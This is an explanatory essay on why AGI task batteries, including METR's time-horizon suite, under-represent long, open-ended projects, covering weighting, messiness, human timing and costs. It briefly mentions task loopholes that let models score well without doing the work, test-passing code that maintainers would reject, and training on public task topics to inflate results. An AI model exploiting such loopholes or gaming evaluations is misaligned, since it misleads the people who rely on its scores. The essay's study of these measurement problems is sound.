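# Long and open-ended projects in tests of whether AI is general

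## What a task battery is and how long its tasks take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the kinds of mental work people do, rather than a narrow set such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody can test a system on all of that work, so researchers judge it by its combined results on a set of tasks, called a task battery. They then use those results to argue for a generality claim, which is the claim that the system can do most of the kinds of work people do. Most tasks in these batteries take people minutes or hours, but much valuable work, such as auditing a company or rewriting a large program, takes days or months.

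To claim that an AI system is general based on task results, evaluators have to decide which population of work the claim covers, sample tasks from it, score each attempt, combine the scores (usually by averaging) and set a threshold above which the system counts as general. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIF-OneDay*, took most of these steps for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser. They chose the everyday work, study and home life of ordinary users as their population and sampled 104 tasks, such as planning a trip to a conference and finding the cheapest way to replace a phone. Each task has a checklist with points for meeting requirements and penalties for serious mistakes. An agent that earns 7 of 10 possible points but loses 2 scores (7 − 2)/10, or 0.5, and an agent whose penalties exceed its points scores 0. Evaluators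 call points for the parts of an unfinished task partial credit. The final score is the unweighted mean over the 104 tasks, and the best of four agents reached 0.645.

Every task has the same weight in that mean, whether a person would need ten minutes for it or all day. There is also no threshold score for calling an agent general. A score of 0.645 can be used to rank an agent against others, but calling it general requires further argument.

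The weakest step in drawing conclusions from a task battery is usually generalizing from its tasks to all human work. A pollster can draw names at random from an electoral roll, but no comparable list of human work exists. People who build batteries choose tasks that they can write down, fit inside a test environment and score. If these requirements exclude a whole class of work, averaging more carefully over the remaining tasks won't correct for the omission.

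### Measuring the length of a task

Task length is the working time a suitably skilled person needs for a task. It is easy to confuse with calendar time, an AI's running time or the number of steps an AI takes. In an invented example, a bookkeeper matches a year of invoices against bank records. She works for six hours, spread over four days because the bank is slow to send a missing statement. An AI agent that has all the files, including that statement, runs for 25 minutes and issues 200 commands. The task length is six hours, and it would still be six hours if a faster agent finished in five minutes, which is the main reason for using human time as the unit.

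Running times and step counts depend heavily on the system being tested. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on the same 46 tasks, all of which an agent does by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM 5.1 averaged 120 rounds of interaction and 92.6 minutes per task. Grok 4.20 averaged 331 rounds, almost three times as many, but took only 69.5 minutes. These averages don't measure how long a person would have needed for the same tasks.

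To find out how long a task takes a person, evaluators have to pay someone skilled to do it and time the attempt, which they call a human baseline. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, did this for many of its software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example in which programmers took about eight hours to speed up a tool that simulates stock trades without breaking any of its functions. METR uses such timings to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. Human times are imprecise because "suitably skilled" covers a wide range of people. Someone who has worked on a codebase for years will fix a fault in it much sooner than an equally good programmer who is new to it.

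### Long work and open-ended work

A project is work that takes a person days or longer and in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Forty unrelated one-hour tasks add up to a working week, but they aren't a project, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinancing in which an investigation of the company's books shapes the loan terms, and the terms go into a financial model that the lenders rely on. When the client corrects a payment amount, somebody has to update the schedule that later calculations use, not just mention the correction in a note about changes.

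A task is open-ended if nobody has fully fixed its goal, finishing point or standard of success in advance. Tasks can be long without being open-ended, and vice versa. Translating a program into another programming language might take a month, but the old program determines almost everything the new one should do. Choosing a research question might take an hour, with no answer sheet to check the choice against.

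A real port shows both the distinction and its limits. Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the language Zig to the language Rust with the help of AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a rewrite of its 535,496 lines would take a small team of engineers a full year. That is a very long piece of work with a well-defined target. (It is also an estimate; no team did the job by hand against a clock. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the work.)

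The goal of a rewrite stays well defined only while the original program doesn't change. In The Pragmatic Engineer's account of how rewrites usually go, a team estimates nine months, but nine months later it has about six more to go because colleagues have kept adding features to the old version. The team eventually gets management to forbid new features for two months so that it can finish. Length and open-endedness are separate by definition, but in practice a longer project leaves more time for its goal to change.

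Most test tasks are neither long nor open-ended. They are verifiable, meaning that a person or, more often, a program can check the result quickly and reliably. They are also low-context, which means they require no prior knowledge of a particular codebase, organisation or client. Lee contrasts this with ordinary workplaces, where tasks are connected, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about whether a job was done well.

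Test builders sometimes remove open-endedness on purpose. Chen and colleagues used AI models to generate more tasks from human-written ones, and discarded or rewrote any with vague requirements. In their example, an instruction to analyse market trends becomes one to calculate a year-over-year growth rate. This is sensible if the aim is a score that two graders will agree on, but it removes the part of the job where an analyst decides what is worth calculating.

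### How short the tests are

Recent benchmark papers often criticize earlier tests as too short. Their figures are useful if readers distinguish machine time from human time. Li and colleagues write that the dominant tests of terminal work and software engineering run for a few minutes to an hour at most, which is machine time. Figures for human time are scarcer and come mainly from METR. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons take people eight hours or less. METR (2026) describes the enlarged suite of January 2026, TH1.1.

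| Work | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in Li and colleagues | AI running time | most trials under 20 minutes |
| AgentIF-OneDay, in Chen and colleagues | AI running time | averages of 8 to 24 minutes, depending on the agent |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, in Li and colleagues | AI running time | 88.9 minutes on average, with a 90-minute limit |
| TH1.1, in METR and Lee | human working time | 31 of 228 tasks take 8 hours or more; the longest about 30 hours |
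| Real projects behind DeliverBench, in Liu and colleagues | span of the original project | weeks to months |
| Rewriting Bun, in The Pragmatic Engineer | estimated team time | a small team for a year |

The rows on running time can't be compared directly with the others, because an agent that finishes in 20 minutes may have done a day of human work or half an hour of it. They do show that "long" in a benchmark's title can mean an hour and a half of computation. The TH1.1 row is a better guide to task length, but only about 14% of its tasks take at least a working day, and the longest take less than 40 hours. By April 2026, Lee judged the suite close to saturation, the point at which models solve most of a test's hardest tasks and the test can no longer distinguish between strong models or set an upper bound on their abilities.

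The projects in the last two rows are ordinary professional work. Liu and colleagues collected theirs from lawyers, investment bankers and other professionals, including checking a company's finances before a deal, drafting contracts and processing reports of drug side effects. They also compared 13 earlier benchmarks of professional and computer work by the size of the unit tested, which in nearly every case was a single task or workflow. By their ratings, 12 of the 13 contain "long-horizon" tasks, but none fully requires an agent to build later tasks on files it produced in earlier ones, and six do so to a limited degree. Because the paper introduces a competing test, its ratings probably favour that test somewhat, but the size of the unit is easy to check in each benchmark's own description.

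Chen and colleagues therefore call for "OneWeek" benchmarks. They note that long tests already exist, but each covers one domain, such as playing a computer game, running a simulated vending-machine business or replicating machine-learning papers. A developer can train a model for that domain and raise its score without making it better at other work of the same length. A test of progress towards *general* intelligence would thus need week-long tasks from many parts of work, study and daily life. That argument seems right. They also claim that the design of a one-day test transfers to a one-week test, but this is more of a hope, because their own tasks reset after each assignment, unlike a week of real work.

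### What two definitions of general AI say about duration

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to make AGI measurable. It rates systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). A "Competent AGI", for instance, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The ratings do not take task length into account. The paper does not include a task battery or specify which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expected that share to be very high, though probably not 100%.

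Morris and colleagues wanted a future battery to include open-ended and interactive tasks that need qualitative judgement. They suspected that such tasks, though hard to score, would resemble valued real-world work better than the usual tests do. They also discussed a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to give a system $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1,000,000. They liked that this test was complex and had many steps, but disliked its narrow focus on profit.

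Under their rule, a single task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to refute the claim that the system is general. A system that passes most of the battery, including new tasks that testers keep adding, can count as general for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or atypical to matter. This reasoning holds only if the added tasks cover all the common kinds of work. Month-long projects are common, but testers rarely add them because they are slow and awkward to test, so a system's failure on them could go unnoticed.

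*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scheme tests abilities instead of jobs and is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data. Each of ten abilities, among them mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, counts for 10% of the score, and AGI means 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

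Planning is worth 1% in this scheme. The sample question concerns a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights run only between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Although the trip lasts two weeks, working out the order of the cities takes only two deductions. London has to come in the middle because of the flights, and Bucharest has to come last because of the friend. GPT-5 got the full point.

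Long-term memory storage, worth 10% of the score, comes closer to testing long projects. One question is about the main conflict in a film the system saw last weekend, and another asks it to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Days pass between learning and recall, but the work itself takes moments. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Developers make up for the missing memory by feeding a model very long texts, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The battery contains no such projects. They also don't offer a forecast of automation, since they set out to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

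Critics of the scheme have mostly objected to the averaging. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that an arithmetic mean can overstate overall competence when one essential faculty is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system scoring 90% with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total.

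Even with a better average, ability tests would not directly measure whether a system can complete a project. Such tests do have the advantage of being short, and a failure points to what is missing, whereas an audit can go wrong for many reasons. Google DeepMind has moved toward ability testing, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the successor to its levels framework, starts from a taxonomy of cognitive abilities. It is natural to infer from a person's abilities that they could handle a project, since an adult with a good memory and sound reasoning can usually learn to run an audit. Whether the same inference holds for machines has to be tested, and Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may not be valid for computing systems. The little direct evidence is discouraging. All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on the finished package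 than on the stages leading up to it, though graders used different checklists for the two.

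## How a shortage of long tasks can raise the score

A test battery with too few long tasks can overstate a system's generality for two reasons. Long tasks may be missing, or may carry so little weight that failing them hardly changes the average. The remaining tasks may also be easier to specify and check than real work, whatever their length. These problems need different remedies. Evaluators could add a dozen month-long projects and still get too high a score if each project came with a precise brief and a program to mark it.

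### Long tasks that are missing or count for little

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, 60 take a person ten minutes, 30 take an hour and 10 take eight hours. A system succeeds in 95% of its attempts at the ten-minute tasks, 80% at the one-hour tasks and 50% at the eight-hour tasks. The evaluators then add five projects that would each take a person 160 hours, or about four working weeks, and the system succeeds in 5% of its attempts at them.

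| Tasks | Success rate | Tasks solved, on average | Human hours | Hours' worth solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of ten minutes | 95% | 57 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 30 of one hour | 80% | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 of eight hours | 50% | 5 | 80 | 40 |
| **The original 100** | | **86** | **120** | **73.5** |
| 5 projects of 160 hours | 5% | 0.25 | 800 | 40 |
| **All 105** | | **86.25** | **920** | **113.5** |

Without the projects, the system scores 86% if every task counts equally. If each task is weighted by the hours a person needs for it, the score is about 61%, because the ten longest tasks make up 80 of the 120 hours. Adding the projects lowers the equally weighted score only to about 82%, but lowers the hour-weighted score to about 12%.

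Adding the projects changes the score by w × (s − S), where S is the score without them, s is the score on the projects alone, and w is their share of the total weight. Weighted by count, the projects make up 5/105 of the total (4.8%) and the gap between S and s is 81 points, so the score drops by about 4 points. Weighted by hours, they make up 800/920 of the total (87%) and the gap is about 56 points, so the score drops by about 49. In a battery with no long tasks, w is zero, so the gap doesn't affect the score, however wide it is.

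When every task counts equally, the score depends very little on the projects. The system would score about 87% if it finished all five every time and about 82% if it never finished one. Someone who saw only the total would have trouble telling a system that can do a month of connected work from one that can't.

The 12% score also depends on a choice, which is to weight tasks by hours. Five projects make up 87% of that score, so one more success among them would raise it by 17 points. The hours in the battery also depend on how many tasks of each length its builders wrote, which may have little to do with how people's working time is divided. Giving each of the four lengths equal weight produces 57.5% from the same results. Evaluators should choose a weighting based on the work that the generality claim covers. Counting requests makes sense if the claim is about the share of requests a system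 can handle. If it is about the share of paid working time, there is a reason to count hours, but the proportions should come from records of real work.

METR's original task suite shows how uneven the proportions can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined three sets of tasks. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. SWAA has more than nine times as many tasks as RE-Bench, but all of them together would take a person about half an hour at most, compared with 56 hours for RE-Bench.

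Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved 100% of the SWAA tasks, 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench. A plain average over the 170 tasks is about 72%. Leaving out the seven RE-Bench research tasks, which the model almost entirely failed, would raise it only to about 75%. METR uses the results mainly to estimate a time horizon rather than an average, but a shortage of long tasks makes that estimate less certain too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the metric, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the best models of 2025 had time horizons in that range.

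The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. TH1.1 has more than twice as many, but METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in its February progress report. Saturation makes omissions more serious, because when a system solves almost every task in a battery, S is close to 100% and can be far above the system's success rate on harder work that the builders left out.

### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

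Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which all three sets of tasks differ from real ones. The first is automatic scoring, which requires answers that a program can read and so leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible judgements of value. One of their examples is an assignment to train a good small language model. A program that checks only the stated targets would accept a model that met them but took a minute to produce each word, even though that model would be useless to whoever asked for it.

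The tasks also involve no other agents, so they don't require predicting what somebody else will do, as negotiating with a supplier, coordinating with a colleague or outwitting a competitor would. None of the SWAA tasks and few of the HCAST tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, whereas an auditor may get only one meeting with the finance director. Some evidence suggests that scarcity matters for AI agents. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to task length required them to work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly.

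Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake heavily, partly because tasks that did would make human baselines more expensive. Kwa and colleagues compare real work to a chess game, where one blunder can ruin a good position. Finally, the settings are mostly static, so files stay as they are until the agent changes them. These two differences probably matter more in longer projects, where an early mistake can spoil more of the later work and the setting has more time to change.

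Test tasks also require little context. In a small experiment in the same paper, Kwa and colleagues gave three models several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer (a programmer who looks after that code) finished it in about five minutes and a skilled outside programmer needed 93, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. The models knew the programming tools well but seemed to struggle with the larger context of a working codebase. A handful of issues can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can fail a short real task even when it solves much longer test tasks.

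Another METR study, *Research Update* (2025), judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on real software issues by two standards. The model passed the maintainers' own automatic tests on 38% of the issues, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes. Task length can't explain the difference, because both standards were applied to attempts at the same issues. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, an article for the software company Tessl, cites a similar METR finding from March 2026 that many solutions that pass a widely used coding test would still fail maintainers' standards.

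### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They defined 16 properties that they expected to be common in real work and to make it harder for AI agents. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has. Some match the differences above, such as a changing environment. Others include that an early mistake could permanently lower the best possible score, that the agent has to find out part of the scoring for itself, and that it has no way to check its answer along the way. Two contractors and a researcher labelled which of the properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had.

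The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so all the tasks were less messy than this common kind of research project.

They then compared the success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from its length. Relative to that prediction, success was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these differences (R² = 0.251). If the trend continued in a straight line from the average task to a research paper with a messiness score of 9, success would drop by about 47 points, but no task in the sample was that messy, so this is only a guess.

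The analysis may also overstate the effect. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were messy, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length.

Progress over time, however, looked similar on messier and less messy tasks. The researchers split the tasks into two groups by messiness, then split each group by length. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was much slower or had levelled off.

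On Witkin's reading of METR's charts in *Against the METR graph*, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closer to real software work. The figure is low partly because the messier tasks are also longer, and it covers only models from 2025 or earlier. But Witkin is right that the success rate is the number that matters for a claim of generality, which is about what a system can do now. Improving on messy tasks at a similar rate to cleaner ones doesn't make up for succeeding at them less often. The similar trend is more useful for forecasting when success on messy tasks will catch up, and even then only for tasks about as messy as those in the sample.

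### Why checkable tasks resemble training tasks

Automatic scoring can also raise results because developers train models on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers therefore need tasks whose results a program can check quickly and reliably, many thousands of times. Evaluators want such tasks too, because they have to rerun their tests on each new model.

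In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa points out that any automatically gradable task can serve as a training environment. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability at all, evaluators would need to make them more realistic than the environments AI companies train on, which he says is hard. The companies have a strong incentive to make their environments realistic and far more money to spend on it.

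This can happen even if the model has never seen the test. A pupil who has practised on hundreds of exam questions will do well on a new exam in the same style, but her mark may be a poor guide to how she would handle independent research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) argues that benchmarks contain tasks that are easier for models than real work, even when no answers have leaked. METR's researchers did not know how large the difference was, or whether it affected only the level of performance or also the speed of improvement.

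Leaked answers are a separate problem. Witkin notes that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which may have been in models' training data. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of similar HCAST tasks in the time-horizon suite. Eleven of these 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could therefore have memorised some answers, but these figures don't show how often they did or how much it raised their scores. New, secret tasks would prevent this, but they would still resemble training tasks if a program could score them.

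Later results are consistent with the idea that training favours checkable work. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of the tasks that called for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other capabilities kept improving exponentially. According to the article, reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. These two tasks can't show that training is the cause, because designing a useful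 evaluation may be harder than most programming.

### When leaving out long tasks doesn't raise the score

In the invented battery, success fell from 95% on the shortest tasks to 5% on the longest. Without such a fall, leaving out long tasks would not inflate the score. In METR's suite, Kwa and colleagues also found that the longer a person needed for a task, the less often models solved it. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. OpenAI's model o3 solved 65% of the HCAST tasks but only 40% of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Length may not explain all of that difference, because the pass marks differed. To pass a RE-Bench task, a model had to match the average score of people who worked for about eight hours, some with AI tools.

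SWE-Lancer, a test made up of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork for which clients paid more than $1 million in total, is an exception. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, even though expensive jobs should generally take longer and so be harder for models. METR's researchers were surprised, because the skills involved seemed close to those in other realistic software tests, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason. If price does track hours, removing the expensive jobs would have left the share of jobs o1 completed about the same. But price may be a poor measure of length, since a client might also pay more for urgent work. The finding weakens the assumption that success always falls with length, but it doesn't show that o1 could do month-long projects as reliably as short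 ones.

The length of the material in a task can be an even worse guide to the task's difficulty. METR looked at tests in which models answer questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR's researchers suspect that a longer video doesn't add many steps to the work, because the question stays about the same size. A person with a video player can also skip to the relevant part, so a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily take an hour to answer.

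Even human working time can be a misleading measure of how hard a task is for a model, because a change that slows people down can help the model. The evidence here comes from only one HCAST task, in which the person or agent has to find a fact in a collection of research files. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and leaving the name of the relevant report out of the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", which didn't match the report's actual name, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the file more often.

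Leaving out long tasks doesn't change the score if the system does as well on them as on the rest. This is likely when a task is long because it repeats similar short ones. A system that solves 90% of one-hour maths problems should solve about 90% of a batch of 1,000 similar ones, so with partial credit it would score about 90% on the batch. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not treat such a batch as a 1,000-hour task.

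A score can even be too low without long tasks, if the short ones are especially difficult for AI. Some builders deliberately keep only questions that the best existing models fail, as Kwa and colleagues note of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It can also happen because a battery mixes different kinds of work. METR estimated in 2025 that models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. On one such test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its builders examined. Suppose a system solves 30% of a battery of 50 one-minute screen tasks. If the evaluators add ten eight-hour programming tasks and the system solves half of them, its score rises to 33% if all tasks count equally, and to almost 50% if they are weighted by length.

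## What it costs to build and time a long task

Adding month-long projects to a test battery would remove one cause of inflated scores, but each project takes a lot of skilled work to prepare. In the METR note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa writes that building tasks and timing people on them were so expensive that his team did the least work it could to establish a sound result. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors says that they made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

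### From real work to a test item

Suppose evaluators want a task that would take a skilled programmer 160 hours, or about four working weeks. They choose the task of moving a small retailer's billing system from an outdated database to a new one. They first need a real billing system, because an invented one would probably lack the odd customer records and unwritten rules that make such work slow. A retailer willing to share its system will want its customers' details removed. Somebody then has to replace them with fake data that keeps the oddities.

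Filan interviewed David Rein, the lead author of HCAST, in September 2025 (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). Rein said that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of the research, ahead of paying people to attempt them, but he gave no figure. Builders can write a task from scratch or find existing work to use. Existing work is more likely to resemble what people do in their jobs, but builders still have to adapt it to their testing software.

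The evaluators next build the environment, a sealed copy of the code, databases and tools that they can reset before each attempt. They also have to maintain it. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the move affected results, its researchers compared five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, though that difference was within the margin of error.

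Next, someone has to write instructions that make clear what counts as finished without revealing how to do the task. An employee could ask a manager about an ambiguous sentence, but METR's tasks involve no such exchanges, so an ambiguity can ruin an attempt by a person or model that would otherwise have succeeded.

Before using the task, the evaluators should have someone other than its author complete it. This confirms that the supplied material is sufficient and that the scoring program accepts a correct result. For the billing system, one such check takes another month of skilled work.

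METR's experience suggests that skipping the check would be unwise. When METR revised its original 170 tasks for TH1.1, it removed 15 and changed 53, so 40% needed some correction. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or a loophole that let a model score well without doing the work. It revised the human time for 26 tasks. The 73 tasks it added came from the existing HCAST collection and had passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. Most of these tasks are far shorter than 160 hours, and a longer task has more files and instructions where a fault can go unnoticed.

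Evaluators also have to decide how to compare people and models fairly. METR gave both the same limited environment and small amount of background. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that people probably benefit more than models from the context and richer surroundings of a real job, so removing these may handicap the people. Insiders can also be many times faster than outsiders, so evaluators must decide whose time to use as the task's length.

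### Paying people to do it

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is calibrated by paying people to attempt its tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. People worked 2,529 hours in all, including time on the SWAA tasks. Because the SWAA tasks are very short, nearly all of those hours went to HCAST and RE-Bench, at an average of about four and a half hours per attempt.

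According to Witkin, the HCAST team paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing successfully and quickly. If METR paid those hourly rates for all 2,529 hours, it spent about $126,000 to $253,000 before bonuses. Rein told Filan that, as he roughly recalled, the HCAST attempts cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands.

Most of the tasks timed with this money take a working day or less. Pay rises in proportion to hours, so at an assumed $100 an hour, timing longer tasks would cost as follows.

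| Task length | One attempt | Three attempts | Thirty tasks, three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $300 | $9,000 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $2,400 | $72,000 |
| 160 hours | $16,000 | $48,000 | $1.44 million |

The last row amounts to 14,400 hours of work, almost six times as much as METR used for its whole original suite. That total assumes every attempt succeeds, but only 51% of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench did. At that rate, three successes on each task would take almost six attempts, and thirty tasks would cost about $2.8 million if failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

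The true figure could be higher still. Rein told Filan that METR has fewer human timings for longer tasks because these tasks need people with more specialised expertise, who charge more, and because people fail at them more often. Some get bored or decide that a task is too hard. A bonus for success is meant to keep people going, but it can also lead them to abandon a hard task early for one they expect to finish. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to its data on how often people succeed, on the grounds that participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

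A month-long task would probably make recruitment harder too. A programmer with a job can do an eight-hour task over a weekend, but would have to take a month off to move the billing system. Evaluators would then be choosing from freelancers and people between jobs, who may not be typical of those who do such projects for a living.

RE-Bench avoids part of the problem by fixing the time allowed. In one of its tasks, an engineer has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled. People work for about eight hours, and the researchers compare the quality of their results. Nobody has to finish, so an imperfect attempt still provides useful information. Researchers could do the same with a 160-hour project, but each attempt would still cost $16,000, and evaluators couldn't tell from a score after 160 hours how long the whole job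 would take.

### Running the models and replacing the task

Each model has to attempt the task several times, because it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each model typically attempts each task eight times. Rein told Filan that a run on METR's longer tasks cost at most about a tenth of what a skilled person would charge. If that ratio held for the billing system, one run would cost up to $1,600 and eight runs up to $12,800. Comparing ten models would cost up to $128,000, more than twice the cost of the three human attempts, and testing each new model would cost up to another $12,800.

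Runs on open-ended research can cost more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR study in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a job that volunteers have turned into a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. METR allowed each run up to $10,000 for computing and other operating costs. Eight runs at that limit would cost $80,000 for one model on one task.

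An expensive task can lose its value if its solution leaks into a model's training data. To replace the billing task, evaluators would need a new system, environment and set of instructions, and another $48,000 for human attempts. They could save money by changing the names and figures in the old task, but a model that had learned the solution might still recognise the task. Leaks can also be partial. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of every task in METR's suite is public, so a company could raise its models' results by training on those topics, perhaps by accident.

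### How METR assigns a task length

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For n people, this means multiplying their times together and taking the nth root. If three engineers need 3, 6 and 12 hours, the product is 216 and its cube root is 6, so the task length is six hours. The ordinary average would be seven. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times vary by multiples, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa writes in the METR note that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

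METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation. If a fourth engineer gave up after ten hours, she would have needed more than ten to finish, so her attempt would be some evidence that six hours is too low. Counting it as ten would raise the geometric mean to 6.8 hours, which would still be too low because ten hours is only her minimum. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they handle it with survival analysis.

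Rein told Filan that failures are harder to interpret than successes. A success proves that someone can complete the task in a certain time, but a failure may only mean that METR misjudged the person's expertise, that the person had never used an essential tool, or that the test software broke. He accepted that failures contain some information, but thought METR would need more people per task to use it well.

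Filan raised a deeper objection to timing only those who succeed. Most people who can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes. Someone who has studied calculus may solve a simple differential equation just as fast, but far fewer people can do it at all. The two problems are equally hard when measured by task length. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out, because other tests already measure it and models do well on them. Task length is meant to measure something closer to the number of steps a worker has to carry out. Expertise and the number of steps are difficult to separate in a long project, because a more expert worker may need fewer steps and avoid many dead ends.

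If nobody has succeeded at a task, or nobody has tried, METR's researchers estimate how long it would take. They did so for 21 of the HCAST tasks in the original suite. Rein's example is a task built on MD5, an old method for turning any file into a short code. The worker gets a modified version of MD5 and has to find two different inputs that produce the same code. Researchers have published attacks on the original MD5, so an estimator has to judge how long a specialist would take to find the right one and adapt it.

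Estimated times are much more common among the long tasks. In TH1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. METR therefore more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number that had measured times. This was a cheap way to make the test harder for strong models, but the lengths of the other 26 tasks depend on researchers' judgement.

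Evaluators can improve on a guess by asking people who have already done the work. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. The Decoder reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors also said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. Someone estimating from the finished code alone could easily miss that time, which would probably make up a large share of any long research project.

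### How far the times could be off

Witkin considers the human completion times the weakest part of METR's work. METR recruited 140 people to attempt HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks. Each attempted about four tasks, and by his count the time-horizon paper had around three successful attempts per task. He argues that three people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general, let alone all people.

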